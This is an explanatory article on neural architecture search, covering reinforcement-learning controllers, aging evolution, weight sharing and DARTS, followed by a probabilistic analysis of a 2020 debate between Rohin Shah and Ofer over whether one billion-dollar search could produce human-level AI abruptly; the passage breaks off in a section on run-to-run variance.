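# Neural architecture search, and whether one very expensive search could find human-level AI without human involvement

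## How an automated search over network designs works

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the design of neural networks by automated trial and error. A program proposes a design, trains a network that follows it, measures how well the network performs, and uses the result to decide what to propose next. Engineers otherwise do this work slowly by hand. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) traces the idea back to 1989, but it drew little attention until late 2016. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, then used 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which networks usually train) for one search, which produced an image classifier about as accurate as the best that people had designed. Research grew quickly after that, and *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1,000 papers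 in two years. The experiments that shaped the field date from 2016 to 2018 and used networks that were small by present standards, often with only a few million weights.

### Architecture, weights and the two loops

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "frog". Its architecture specifies which operations the calculation contains and how they connect. Networks for images commonly use convolutions and pooling. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the picture and responds to the same local pattern wherever it appears. Pooling replaces each small patch with its average or largest value. The weights are the numbers inside the operations, and two networks with the same architecture but different weights can differ greatly in accuracy.

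People usually choose a network's architecture, and training sets its weights. During training, the network predicts the answers to examples whose answers are known, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

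A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so a fair score has to come from examples it was not trained on. Most of the early searches used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny labelled photographs. Zoph and Le trained each network on 45,000 of them and scored it on another 5,000, the validation set. They used the remaining 10,000, the test set, only once, to score the winning design. A separate test set matters more in a search than elsewhere, because a program that compares thousands of designs on the same 5,000 images will tend to pick one that suits those particular images, making the winner's validation score slightly too high.

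A search therefore has two loops, one inside the other. White and colleagues write the problem like this, where $a$ is an architecture, $A$ is the set of all architectures allowed, $w$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss:

$$\min_{a \in A} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a),\, a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand half of the formula is the inner loop, which keeps the design fixed and finds the weights that do best on the training examples. The left-hand half is the outer loop, which finds the design that, with its own best weights, has the lowest loss on the validation examples. Taken literally, each step of the outer loop requires training a network to completion, and nearly all the inventive work in the field has gone into avoiding this. People supply everything else in the formula, including the examples,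 the training recipe, the definition of success and the set $A$.

### Search space, search strategy, evaluation

Elsken and colleagues divide every neural architecture search method into three parts, and papers such as *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI* (2026) still use this division.

The search space is the set of all designs the program can propose. It can hold a few thousand designs or far more than $10^{20}$. Somebody has to decide what it includes. A narrow space built from components that already work makes a good design easy to find but excludes most designs nobody has thought of. A wide space of primitive components leaves room for real novelty, but the search has to run much longer. White and colleagues point out that most popular spaces were inspired by the best hand-made networks of the day.

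The search strategy is the rule for choosing which design to try next. It has to balance refining designs that scored well against exploring different ones. A program that only makes small improvements to its current best design can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere in the space. The simplest strategy, random search, draws designs at random and keeps the best. It doesn't use earlier results to choose later designs, so it is the natural baseline for strategies that do.

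Evaluation gives each candidate (one design proposed during a search) a score. Full training gives the most accurate score but takes the most computation. Most searches therefore use a proxy evaluation, in which they train a smaller version of the network, stop after a few epochs, or extrapolate from the early part of training. Researchers who only want to compare search strategies can skip training and look up scores in a benchmark that records the results of training every design in a small search space. NAS-Bench-101, the first such benchmark, covers 423,624 designs.

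### How large a search space gets

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most influential search space of the period, called NASNet. The best hand-made image networks repeat a few small patterns many times, so Zoph and colleagues searched only for the pattern, which they called a cell, and stacked copies of it. The space has normal cells, which keep the image at its present size, and reduction cells, which halve its height and width. People choose how many normal cells come between reduction cells and how many filters the convolutions have, while the search decides only what goes on inside the cells. A cell found on CIFAR-10 with relatively little compute can then be used in a bigger stack for a harder set of images.

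Each cell takes as input the outputs of the two cells before it. It then makes five pairwise combinations. Each combination applies an operation to one existing result, applies an operation to a second result (or to the same one again), and adds the two outputs. Later combinations can use the sum. After the fifth combination, the cell collects every result that hasn't been used and passes them on.

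That description is enough to count the designs. The version of the space used in 2018 offered eight operations, among them several sizes of convolution, two kinds of pooling and "do nothing". The first combination chooses each of its inputs from 2 results, the second from 3, and so on up to 6 for the fifth, and $2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 6 = 720$. Every combination has two inputs, which gives $720^2$. Ten operations with eight options each give $8^{10}$. For one cell, then:

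$$720^2 \times 8^{10} = 518{,}400 \times 1{,}073{,}741{,}824 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{14}$$

The normal cell and the reduction cell are independent, so there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible pairs, the square of the number of possible cells.

Some of these descriptions specify the same network, because swapping the two halves of a combination doesn't change their sum. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) gives the same count of $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ for a single cell and estimates that about $10^{12}$ distinct cells remain after removing duplicates. Squaring that estimate gives roughly $10^{24}$ distinct pairs. The paper also explains that the original NASNet space had 13 operations, which it reduced to eight by dropping those the 2017 search had never used.

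One of the large searches of 2018 tried 20,000 candidates, or about one in every $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ descriptions and one in every $5 \times 10^{19}$ distinct designs. No conceivable budget would be enough to try more than a tiny fraction of a space this size. A search can still succeed for two different reasons. Similar designs may get similar scores, so that each result helps the program choose where to look next. Or good designs may be so common that it hardly matters where the program looks. A success alone does not show which reason explains it.

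### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Zoph and Le started by noting that a string of symbols can describe a network. For a plain stack of convolutional layers, the string lists each layer's filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7), filter width (the same options) and number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). A second, much smaller neural network, called the controller, produces the string one symbol at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every option based on the symbols so far, and a random draw from those probabilities picks the symbol. The same controller can therefore produce many different designs, and the designs get better as its probabilities improve.

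To improve them, Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 50 epochs and turned its validation accuracy into a reward $R$. They used the cube of the accuracy, which stretches differences near the top: 93% and 94% become 0.804 and 0.831. The aim is to raise the expected reward. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a filter is 3 wide or 5 wide with nothing in between, and so accuracy has no slope to follow from one design to the next. The controller's probabilities do change smoothly, however. The update, known as a policy gradient, works on those:

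$$\nabla_{\theta} J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, \dots, a_1;\, \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights, $J$ the expected reward, $m$ the number of candidates in a batch, $T$ the length of the string and $a_t$ its $t$-th symbol. The term with the logarithm gives the direction to move $\theta$ to make the symbol more likely. The bracketed term determines whether $\theta$ moves that way or the opposite way, and how far. The baseline $b$ is a running average of earlier results. If $b$ is 0.80, a candidate that earns 0.83 makes its symbols slightly more likely next time, and one that earns 0.75 makes its symbols less likely, by a larger step. Without the baseline, every candidate would make its own symbols more likely, whether it was good or bad, and the useful signal would take far longer to distinguish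 from the noise.

The method assigns credit crudely, because every symbol in a good design gets the same multiplier, even those that contributed nothing. Only averaging over many candidates separates the symbols that helped from those that didn't, which is one reason the method needs so many trials. Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller with eight candidates each, which is why they used 800 GPUs. They started with networks of 6 layers, added two layers after every 1,600 candidates, and stopped after 12,800 candidates. They then took the design with the best validation score, tuned its training settings, trained it fully and measured an error of 3.65% on the test images.

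Zoph and colleagues used the same scheme in 2017 to search for cells, with a newer form of the policy gradient. Reinforcement learning has since fallen out of favor. White and colleagues report that it performed worse than evolution and Bayesian optimization in direct comparisons. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to pick a promising design to try next.

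### Aging evolution

The evolutionary method in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) needs no controller and hardly any mathematics. It keeps a population of $P$ trained designs and works in cycles. With the paper's settings, a run in the NASNet space goes as follows.

1. Draw $P = 100$ designs at random, then train and score each one.
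2. Pick $S = 25$ members of the population at random. The same member may come up more than once.
3. Take the best scorer among those 25, copy its design and make one random change to the copy.
4. Train and score the changed copy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, however good it is.
6. Go back to step 2 until the run has scored 20,000 designs, then return the best of all of them, including those long since removed.

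The random change is as small as possible: it either replaces one operation with another or reconnects one input to a different earlier result. In one cycle out of twenty, the search makes no change and trains the copy again. A pair of cells contains 20 operations, with seven alternatives each, and 20 inputs, with 60 alternatives in total, so a single change can turn a design into any of about 200 others.

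The number $S$ sets how greedy the search is. With $S = 1$, the parent is chosen at random regardless of score, and the procedure becomes a kind of random search. With 25 draws from 100, the current best design is in the sample about 22% of the time, so it has many descendants but does not take over at once. Real and colleagues describe the method as "random search plus selection". It keeps no record of why a design did well, and the only information it carries forward is the current population of 100 designs.

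Step 5 is unusual because it removes the oldest network, whereas older versions of the method discard the worst member of each sample. Real and colleagues conjecture that removing the oldest helps because a network's score depends partly on luck, since training starts from random weights. If only the worst were discarded, a mediocre design that happened to train well once could stay in the population for the whole run and fill it with its offspring. When every member leaves after 100 cycles, a design can persist only through copies, and each copy has to be trained from scratch and scored again. To support this explanation, they built an artificial search space in which noisy scores were the only difficulty, and removing the oldest did better there too.

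The scores in step 4 came from a proxy evaluation. Each candidate was a small network, with three normal cells per stack and 24 filters in the first layers, and it trained for only 25 epochs. After the search, Real and colleagues enlarged the 20 best designs to six cells per stack and 32 filters or more, and trained them for 600 epochs. The method therefore relies on designs ranking in roughly the same order at both sizes.

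Even so the bill was large. One run kept 450 GPUs busy for about 7 days, which makes $450 \times 7 \times 24 = 75{,}600$ GPU-hours, or about 3.8 GPU-hours per candidate. A single GPU would have needed more than eight and a half years. To compare evolution with reinforcement learning and with random search, Real and colleagues made five such runs of each, so the whole comparison consumed something like 1.1 million GPU-hours. (How far the five runs agreed with one another comes later.)

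### Weight sharing, and search by gradient

Most of that money went on training networks from scratch, recording one number and discarding the trained weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping the weights. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every operation on every possible connection. Each candidate is a route through this network, and two candidates that both put a 3-by-3 convolution in the same place use the same weights there.

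Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed while the shared weights are trained on one pass through the training images. Each small batch of images adjusts only the weights used by one newly drawn candidate. In the second phase, the shared weights stay fixed while the controller takes about 2,000 of the policy-gradient steps described above, with accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. At the end, the program draws several designs, scores each quickly with the shared weights, and trains only the best one from scratch. The whole search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

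*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that a search that shares weights among candidate designs is not guaranteed to converge, and that no single design can reach its best performance while its weights also have to serve all the others. The lower scores don't prevent a fair comparison if every candidate's score drops by about the same amount, but whether that happens has to be tested by experiment.

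Once all the candidates sit inside one network, the controller itself becomes dispensable. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed it by making the choice of operation gradual. In place of one operation, each connection in the cell carries a weighted blend of all the operations in the set $O$:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'})} \; o(x)$$

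The fraction is a softmax, a standard way to turn arbitrary numbers into positive shares that add up to one. DARTS has eight options per connection, one of which is "no connection". All the $\alpha$ values start at zero, so each option begins with a share of one eighth. If one value rises to 2 while the rest stay at zero, its option's share grows to about 51%. A cell in the search has 14 connections, which makes 112 $\alpha$ values, or 224 for the two kinds of cell. These 224 numbers are the architecture during the search. Because they vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them just as it adjusts weights.

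What results is the two-level problem from the start of this section, with $\alpha$ in the place of $a$. An exact solution would train the weights to completion after every tiny change in $\alpha$. DARTS takes a shortcut and alternates two updates:

- change $\alpha$ along the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big)$;
- change $w$ along the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$.

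The expression inside the first update approximates fully trained weights by moving the current weights forward a single training step of size $\xi$. A version that needs even less computation sets $\xi$ to zero, treating the current weights as if they were already the best ones. Its designs had a test error of 3.00% on CIFAR-10, against 2.76% for the full method. Using different images for the two updates matters a good deal. When Liu and colleagues used all the images for both, while still alternating the updates, the error rose to 4.16%, presumably because the architecture began to fit the training examples, much as weights do.

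At the end of the search, DARTS turns the blend back into a definite design. For each combination, it keeps the two strongest operations and drops the others, then trains the resulting network from scratch. The final design therefore differs slightly from the one the search was optimizing, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The alternating scheme remains the textbook account of gradient-based search, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) presents it in the same form. White and colleagues note that the division into three parts does not fit these methods, because strategy and evaluation are a single process.

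### What the early searches cost

| Search | Designs trained one by one | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, whole networks (2016) | 12,800 | 800 GPUs, up to 28 days | up to 22,400 |
| Controller, NASNet cells (2017) | 20,000 | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 |
| Aging evolution, NASNet cells (2018) | 20,000 | 450 GPUs, 7 days | 3,150 |
| ENAS (2018) | none during the search | 1 GPU, under 16 hours | under 0.7 |
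| DARTS (2018) | none during the search | 1 GPU, 1 day | 1 |

The figures are rough. The GPUs were of different models and speeds, and reports of how long the 2016 search took differ. Zoph and colleagues give 28 days, Elsken and colleagues three to four weeks, and White and colleagues two weeks. The DARTS row is for one run, but Liu and colleagues made four and kept the best. Even so, the GPU time needed for a search fell by a factor of 10,000 or more in under two years. Part of the reduction came from the move to cells, which handed part of the design back to people, who now decided the whole outer structure in advance. Zoph and colleagues credit this move with a speed-up of about seven times. Most of the rest of the reduction came from shared weights.

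These searches were all meant to find a somewhat better model of images or text. In principle, the same procedure can run over any space of designs with any score, so some people have asked whether it could find human-level AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Suppose somebody spends about $1 billion on a single search over a space wide enough to contain such a system. In an online exchange about how abruptly advanced AI might arrive, one side argued that this search could succeed even if every earlier, cheaper search had found nothing close, and that the first human-level system might therefore appear before any system that fell just short. The other side argued that somebody running a cheaper search would have found the slightly weaker system first.

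## The argument over a billion-dollar search

The exchange began under issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, posted on January 2, 2020. In that issue, Rohin Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020) summarized interviews with four researchers, including Shah himself, who were fairly optimistic about AI. Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Much of his confidence depended on progress being gradual, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. If AI instead arrived through a discontinuity, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was far less sure of that number.

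In the comments, Shah asked how an AI's abilities could suddenly explode, and whether somebody would have to stumble on the correct mathematical principles of intelligence by trial and error. A commenter using the name Ofer replied that nobody would need any principles, and gave the billion-dollar search as an example. In this scenario, a leading laboratory runs the search over a slightly new search space and finds a complicated architecture. After a great deal of training, a model with that architecture turns out to be "an AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

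Neither Shah nor Ofer defined AGI. When Shah spoke of "human-level AGI", Ofer asked whether that meant passing a strong version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Ofer suspected that the first trained model to pass might already be far beyond human ability. The discussion below takes the target to be human-level AI as defined earlier.

### The scenario and the objections to it

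Ofer had in mind a local search, which improves designs step by step, rather than a random search. Such a search may train several almost-human-level designs before the human-level one. The scenario requires only that no system built *before* that run came close to human level. Ofer thought this particularly plausible if nobody had run a search of similar size before, or if the run took a path through the space unlike the paths of earlier runs, because it started from a different random seed or because the space itself was slightly new. The run might also get lucky, since a local search sometimes ends at a local optimum much better than the ones most runs reach.

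Shah first argued that researchers who work by trial and error don't go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion search without trying $10 million on the way. They would skip the intermediate sizes only if they had a compelling reason to expect success at the larger size alone, and then they would no longer be working by trial and error. Ofer conceded most of this and was willing to suppose that somebody runs a $100 million search just before the decisive one, but had no firm view on whether that search would produce something close to human level.

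The second objection was that more money had so far bought relatively small improvements in architecture search, and Shah saw no reason to expect anything different from the next three or four tenfold increases in spending. Ofer distrusted this extrapolation because anyone projecting deep learning forward from the data available before 2011 would have missed what happened between 2011 and 2019. Shah answered that the change in 2012 was in how much computation people used, and that a trend plotted against computation instead of calendar years would probably have held up fairly well. He added that his view didn't depend on this, because past failed forecasts might show that a jump can't be ruled out, but they give no reason to think this particular jump is likely.

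He also asked why all the earlier paths had ended so much lower. If the answer was luck, he thought, then the path was itself delicate, and the scenario relied on a coincidence without saying so. Finally, he objected that designs just short of human level should be easier to find than human-level ones, so somebody would find one of the lesser designs first. The mathematics below mostly concerns this last objection.

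Ofer also suggested that architecture search could do an important part of the trial and error of research without human involvement. Shah replied that removing people produces a discontinuity only if the replacement is much cheaper, faster or better than they were, and only if the jump comes as soon as it takes over. Otherwise the automated process becomes the new baseline and later systems improve on it step by step. Architecture search fairly clearly fails the second condition, since researchers had been running it for years by 2020 with no such jump. Ofer answered that some gains come from adding computation and data to an existing design, as when OpenAI scaled up its language model GPT to make GPT-2, and that in those cases there was nobody to replace.

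### What would count as a jump

Ofer and Shah disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Ofer took Shah to mean that the researchers who build the first AGI are very unlikely to be surprised by it, in the sense of thinking, just before they succeed, that success within 30 days is very unlikely. Shah agreed with that claim but had been thinking of the economy. His test was whether a one-year doubling of world output would begin before the first four-year doubling had ended. A search could completely surprise its operators without meeting this test if the resulting system took a decade to change the economy.

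*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, the research group that also conducted the four interviews, uses a third, more general measure. The group extrapolates past progress on a metric and counts how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance delivers. Advances worth more than about ten years are rare on metrics that people care about, and the group had verified around five. It found no argument that persuaded it that a large discontinuity near AGI is more likely than this very low base rate suggests, though it called the question open.

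AI Impacts reviewed several arguments that bear on the billion-dollar search. One is that if searching for a design takes far more computation than training it, and training far more than running it, then whoever finds the design can immediately run a great many copies. AI Impacts replied that the copies would normally replace slightly worse software that was already running everywhere, so they would enlarge an existing jump but wouldn't create one. Another argument is that larger amounts of hardware might bring disproportionately large gains. If so, developers would presumably have bought the hardware already, and it would be odd for such a cheap improvement to remain unused until the last moment.

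The base rate still matters for a new search space, even though there is no earlier progress in that space to extrapolate, because a system can be the first of its kind without being far ahead at anything useful. AI Impacts argues roughly that a first system with large economic effects should also produce a jump on older and broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that those measures rarely jump. *Foom & Doom 1* takes a position closer to the view that a new approach would escape the base rate. It expects superintelligence to come from a "brain-like" approach very different from language models, and guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree.

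An almost-human-level system can look unimpressive even on a good measure. Shah suspected that almost every task requires the same few underlying abilities, such as the ability to learn from a culture, at near-human levels. If so, the number of tasks at which AI beats people would stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the underlying abilities improved smoothly. A $100 million search could therefore produce an almost-human-level system whose importance few people recognized. The argument about searching depends on whether such a system would exist, not on whether people would recognize its importance.

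### Ten times as many draws

The simplest model of the billion-dollar search is random search. Ofer rejected this model, rightly, but it gives a baseline for the effect of money alone. As Shah pointed out, going from $100 million to $1 billion pays for up to ten times as many candidates, or for candidates up to ten times as large. Take the number first. If each draw has a chance $p$ of being a human-level design, $n$ draws find at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and

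$$1-(1-p)^{10n} \;\le\; 10\,\big[1-(1-p)^n\big].$$

So ten times as many draws give at most ten times the chance of success. If the $100 million search has a 1% chance, the $1 billion search has a little under 10%.

Shah then asked how much better the best design gets. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected best of $n$ draws is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.990 for 100 draws and 0.999 for 1,000. Almost all the improvement has already happened by the hundredth draw. He allowed that real scores would be more bottom-heavy than this, with many bad designs and few good ones, and expected local search to make up for it. The shape of the distribution matters a great deal, though:

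| Scores of random designs | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 10,000 | Effect of ten times the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | removes about 90% of the remaining distance to 1 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 | adds a slowly shrinking amount |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.19 | 7.49 | 9.79 | adds 2.30 |
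| Pareto, minimum 1, tail exponent 2 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 177 | multiplies by 3.16 |

A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail. With exponent 2, the share of designs scoring above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so doubling the required score only divides the number of qualifying designs by four. Under an exponential distribution, the share is $e^{-x}$, which shrinks much faster at high scores.

The uniform case is less informative than it looks because, for any distribution, the best of $n$ random draws sits on average $n/(n+1)$ of the way up the ranking of all designs. The best of 100 is around the 99th percentile and the best of 1,000 around the 99.9th. Shah's calculation is therefore correct about rank, but how much the step from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile improves ability depends on the distribution of scores. The step adds almost nothing if scores are uniform but triples the result if they follow the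 Pareto curve above.

Even the Pareto row doesn't show a discontinuity. Each tenfold increase in draws multiplies the expected best score by the same factor, so someone who had seen the results of the $1 million, $10 million and $100 million searches could predict the next figure. A real surprise in this model also requires luck, and heavy tails make large strokes of luck much more common. With exponential scores, a search of 1,000 draws has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a best score at least twice the median best score for searches of that size. With the Pareto scores, that chance is about 16%, and the chance of reaching ten times the median is still 0.7%.

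Money spent on larger candidates may give the billion-dollar search an advantage that the table leaves out. A design that fails as a small network may succeed as a big one, and then no number of small candidates would have revealed it. Shah thought this unlikely to matter, because increases in size had not usually produced enormous leaps in practice, and he saw no other reason why a larger model should make the difference between human-level AI and nothing close to it.

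### How common near-misses would have to be

Ofer supposed that human-level designs make up $10^{-10}$ of the designs a search can reach. Shah answered that almost-human-level designs would be more common, perhaps $10^{-9}$, so the search would be more likely to find one of those first.

With those numbers, the conclusion doesn't follow for a sequence of searches. Suppose the large search makes $10^9$ random draws. The expected number of human-level designs is $10^9 \times 10^{-10} = 0.1$, so the chance of finding at least one is $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%. An earlier search with a tenth of the budget makes only $10^8$ draws, but almost-human-level designs are ten times as common. The expected number of those is therefore also $10^8 \times 10^{-9} = 0.1$, and the chance of finding at least one is again 9.5%. The two searches are independent in this model, so even if the large search succeeds,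 there is a 90.5% chance that the earlier one found no almost-human-level designs.

If almost-human-level designs make up $10^{-7}$ of the space instead, the earlier search expects to find ten of them and misses them all only once in about 22,000 attempts. More generally, write $\lambda$ for the number of human-level designs the large search expects to find, $r$ for the number of near-misses per human-level design, and $b$ for how many times larger the budget is than the earlier one. Then

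$$P(\text{earlier search finds no near-miss}) \approx e^{-\lambda r/b}.$$

With a tenfold step in budget, so $b=10$, this gives:

| Near-misses per human-level design | Large search is a long shot ($\lambda=0.1$) | Large search is more likely than not to succeed ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | practically zero |

Shah's objection therefore requires the ratio of near-misses to human-level designs to be much larger than the ratio between the two search budgets. If the large search is unlikely to succeed, there must be about 300 near-misses for every human-level design to give the earlier search a 95% chance of finding a near-miss. If the large search has a good chance of success, about 30 are enough. Several earlier searches would also help Shah's case. When searches draw independently at random from the same space, only the total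 number of earlier draws matters, so ten $100 million searches are as informative as one $1 billion search, and $b$ falls to 1.

Shah thought $10^{-10}$ was absurdly generous and described a more realistic space, with a thousand parameters and ten possible settings for each. If a single design is best, it makes up $10^{-1000}$ of that space. He expected $r$ to be large, with almost-human-level designs outnumbering human-level ones by several factors of ten. There are $1{,}000 \times 9 = 9{,}000$ designs that differ from the best one in a single parameter, and about 40 million that differ in exactly two. If changing one or two parameters does only a little damage, all of these are near-misses, which supports Shah's view and makes $r$ far larger than any plausible step in budget.

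The same numbers also make random sampling useless. Forty million near-misses are only about $4 \times 10^{-993}$ of a space of $10^{1000}$ designs, so nobody will ever draw one at random. A search could reach that region only by climbing, or improving designs step by step, and whether it gets there depends on where its climbs start and stop.

### Climbing, and getting stuck

Ofer argued that for a local search, the only almost-human-level designs to count are those from which no path leads to a better one, because the search can end there. Many other almost-human-level designs may lie on a path to human level, and a search that reaches one of them will continue past it.

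A made-up example shows how much this can change. Suppose that the $1 billion run trains a million candidates, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of landing at the foot of a slope that leads to human-level AI. From there, the search needs another 1,000 candidates to climb through every intermediate level to the top. The large run succeeds about 63% of the time. An earlier run with 100,000 candidates never finds the slope about 90.5% of the time, climbs all the way to human-level AI about 9.4% of the time, and runs out of money partway up about 0.1% of the time. The earlier run therefore almost never produces a near-miss, even though the slope has many of them. As Ofer described, everyone outside the successful run would see an abrupt jump, even though progress within the run was gradual.

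Some slopes might also stop at an almost-human level. If a candidate is 100 times as likely to land on one of these as on the good slope, and searches restart elsewhere when they get stuck, the earlier run will almost certainly find a near-miss. Shah's objection then applies to slopes as it did to designs. In his last comment in the exchange, he argued more generally that whatever allows the $1 billion search to reach human level, reaching *almost* human level should require slightly less of it, and the $100 million search would have had that much.

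This reply is convincing if success depends on something that increases steadily with spending, such as the number of candidates tested on a slope that earlier searches had already found. It is weaker if success depends on a rare starting point, because a run that misses the slope has no partial success. Shah could still say that good slopes are seldom so isolated, and he may well be right, but that is a claim about real search spaces and doesn't follow from the argument itself.

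### Fragile designs

Early in the exchange, Shah introduced the idea of a fragile design, one that stops working after even a slight change. He thought human-level AI could arrive suddenly only if its design were fragile, since otherwise slightly different and slightly worse versions would have worked earlier. But a local search can't find a fragile design unless it starts there, because all the nearby designs score badly and their scores don't guide the search toward it.

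In the space with a thousand parameters, a search might be three settings away from the human-level design. If each correct setting improves the score, the search can try single changes at random and keep the ones that help. On average, it needs 3,000 trials to find the first correct setting, 4,500 for the second and 9,000 for the third, or 16,500 in total. If the score improves only when all three are right, the search has to change all three at once, and only one of about $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ possible triple changes is correct.

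A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a forum post about human evolution, discusses the biological version of this. The commenter says one lucky mutation could conceivably have changed 50 things at once, all of them necessary for human culture, but considers this extraordinarily unlikely and supposes that simpler changes made culture possible.

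The scenario seems to face a dilemma. If the human-level design is fragile, the search won't find it, and if it isn't fragile, neighboring designs will be almost human-level too. Ofer accepted that the design isn't fragile but argued that this is no problem for the scenario, because the neighbors may all turn up within the same run, as on the slope above. Shah then applied the argument to the choice of search. If research is itself trial and error, then choosing which search to run is a step in a local search over ideas, and one can ask why the neighboring choices, such as a slightly smaller search or a slightly different space, yielded nothing close to human level. Ofer answered that the billion-dollar run may itself contain much of that search over ideas, and that it needn't begin in a world that already has almost-human-level models.

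There is also a middle case between the two branches, in which a good design is separated from everything around it by a gap only two changes wide. In the same space, the right double change is one of about 40 million. A search that makes 40 million attempts crosses the gap about 63% of the time, and one that makes a tenth as many crosses it about 9.5% of the time. Small searches would all stop at the edge of the gap, while a large one might get across. Moderate fragility therefore supports the scenario, which extreme fragility can't do, provided that the designs on the near side are also well short of human level.

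### One very large training run

Ofer suggested that the argument might apply even without a search over architectures. One can regard each gradient descent update to the weights, or a long sequence of updates, as a step in a search. On this view, a $1 billion training run on a single huge network is also an automated search that might arrive at human-level AI.

The extension makes the scenario broader and also changes what supports it. There is now only one candidate, so the calculations about rare designs among many draws no longer apply. The decisive question is how ability depends on the size and length of training. A long run passes through all its intermediate stages, and its operators can save and test the network at any of them. They will usually have trained smaller versions beforehand as well. For the result to be a discontinuity, those smaller versions have to fall far short even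 though they share the same design and much the same data, which is close to saying that ability jumps at some size. Shah thought that practice up to 2020 gave no reason to expect this. (How general systems in fact arrived comes later.)

Shah also doubted that reaching human level, by whatever route, would by itself set off an explosion. A human-level system would presumably advance AI research about as fast as people do. Each improvement would help it make the next, but he regarded this compounding as the standard picture of continuous growth, not a jump. AI Impacts likewise notes that such a feedback loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one from outside if it ran fast enough.

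### Premises that experiments can test

No experiment so far can settle the scenario directly, but the argument depends on several quantities that people can measure in ordinary searches. The easiest to measure is the spread in final scores between runs. Ofer's lucky run requires searches that differ only in their seed to end at very different levels. If final scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 earlier runs sits on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A new run that gained nothing from its larger budget would have roughly a 1-in-18,000 chance of beating that mark by two more standard deviations. So a small spread would make the appeal to luck very weak. A large spread would help Ofer only if the distribution also had a heavy tail, because under a normal distribution it would raise the best earlier score too.

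Comparing a local search with random search tests whether scores help guide the search. If the local search does hardly better than random draws, the calculations about draws apply roughly unchanged, and near-misses need only be common enough relative to the budget. If it does much better, similar designs must tend to get similar scores, at least in the parts of the space it visits. That makes a long series of improvements possible, but it also suggests that a good design has many good neighbors. The comparison can mislead if scores are flat across nearly all of the space but rise along one long slope, because guidance would seem useless in small searches until one of them found the slope.

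The most direct evidence is how the best result changes as the search budget grows. An experimenter can run the same search with ten times as many candidates, then with candidates ten times as large, and plot the best result each time. A smooth curve, flat or rising, would support Shah, because researchers could then use the results of a $100 million search to predict roughly what a $1 billion search would find. Sudden steps at larger budgets, or a few runs far above the curve, would support Ofer.

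## How much repeated runs of the same search differ

Ofer's lucky run depends on how much repeated runs of one search differ. Published figures on this are easy to misread because researchers use "variance" for three quantities. The first is retraining noise, the slight change in a design's score each time somebody trains it. The second is the spread in the best score across repeats of the whole search. The third is how much the designs that the runs end on differ, which can be a lot even when their scores are almost equal. The spread across whole searches matters most for the scenario and takes the most compute to measure.

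Liu and colleagues ran DARTS, their gradient-based search, four times, kept the cell with the best validation score and trained that cell ten times. They report a test error of 2.76 ± 0.09%. The 0.09 is the standard deviation of those ten trainings, so it measures only retraining noise, not how much the searches differ.

### Retraining noise and lucky scores

Retraining noise is small (the 0.09 above) for a finished design that trains for hundreds of epochs. It is much larger during a search, when candidates are small and train only briefly. Real and colleagues observed a standard deviation in accuracy of about one percentage point in their evolution experiments.

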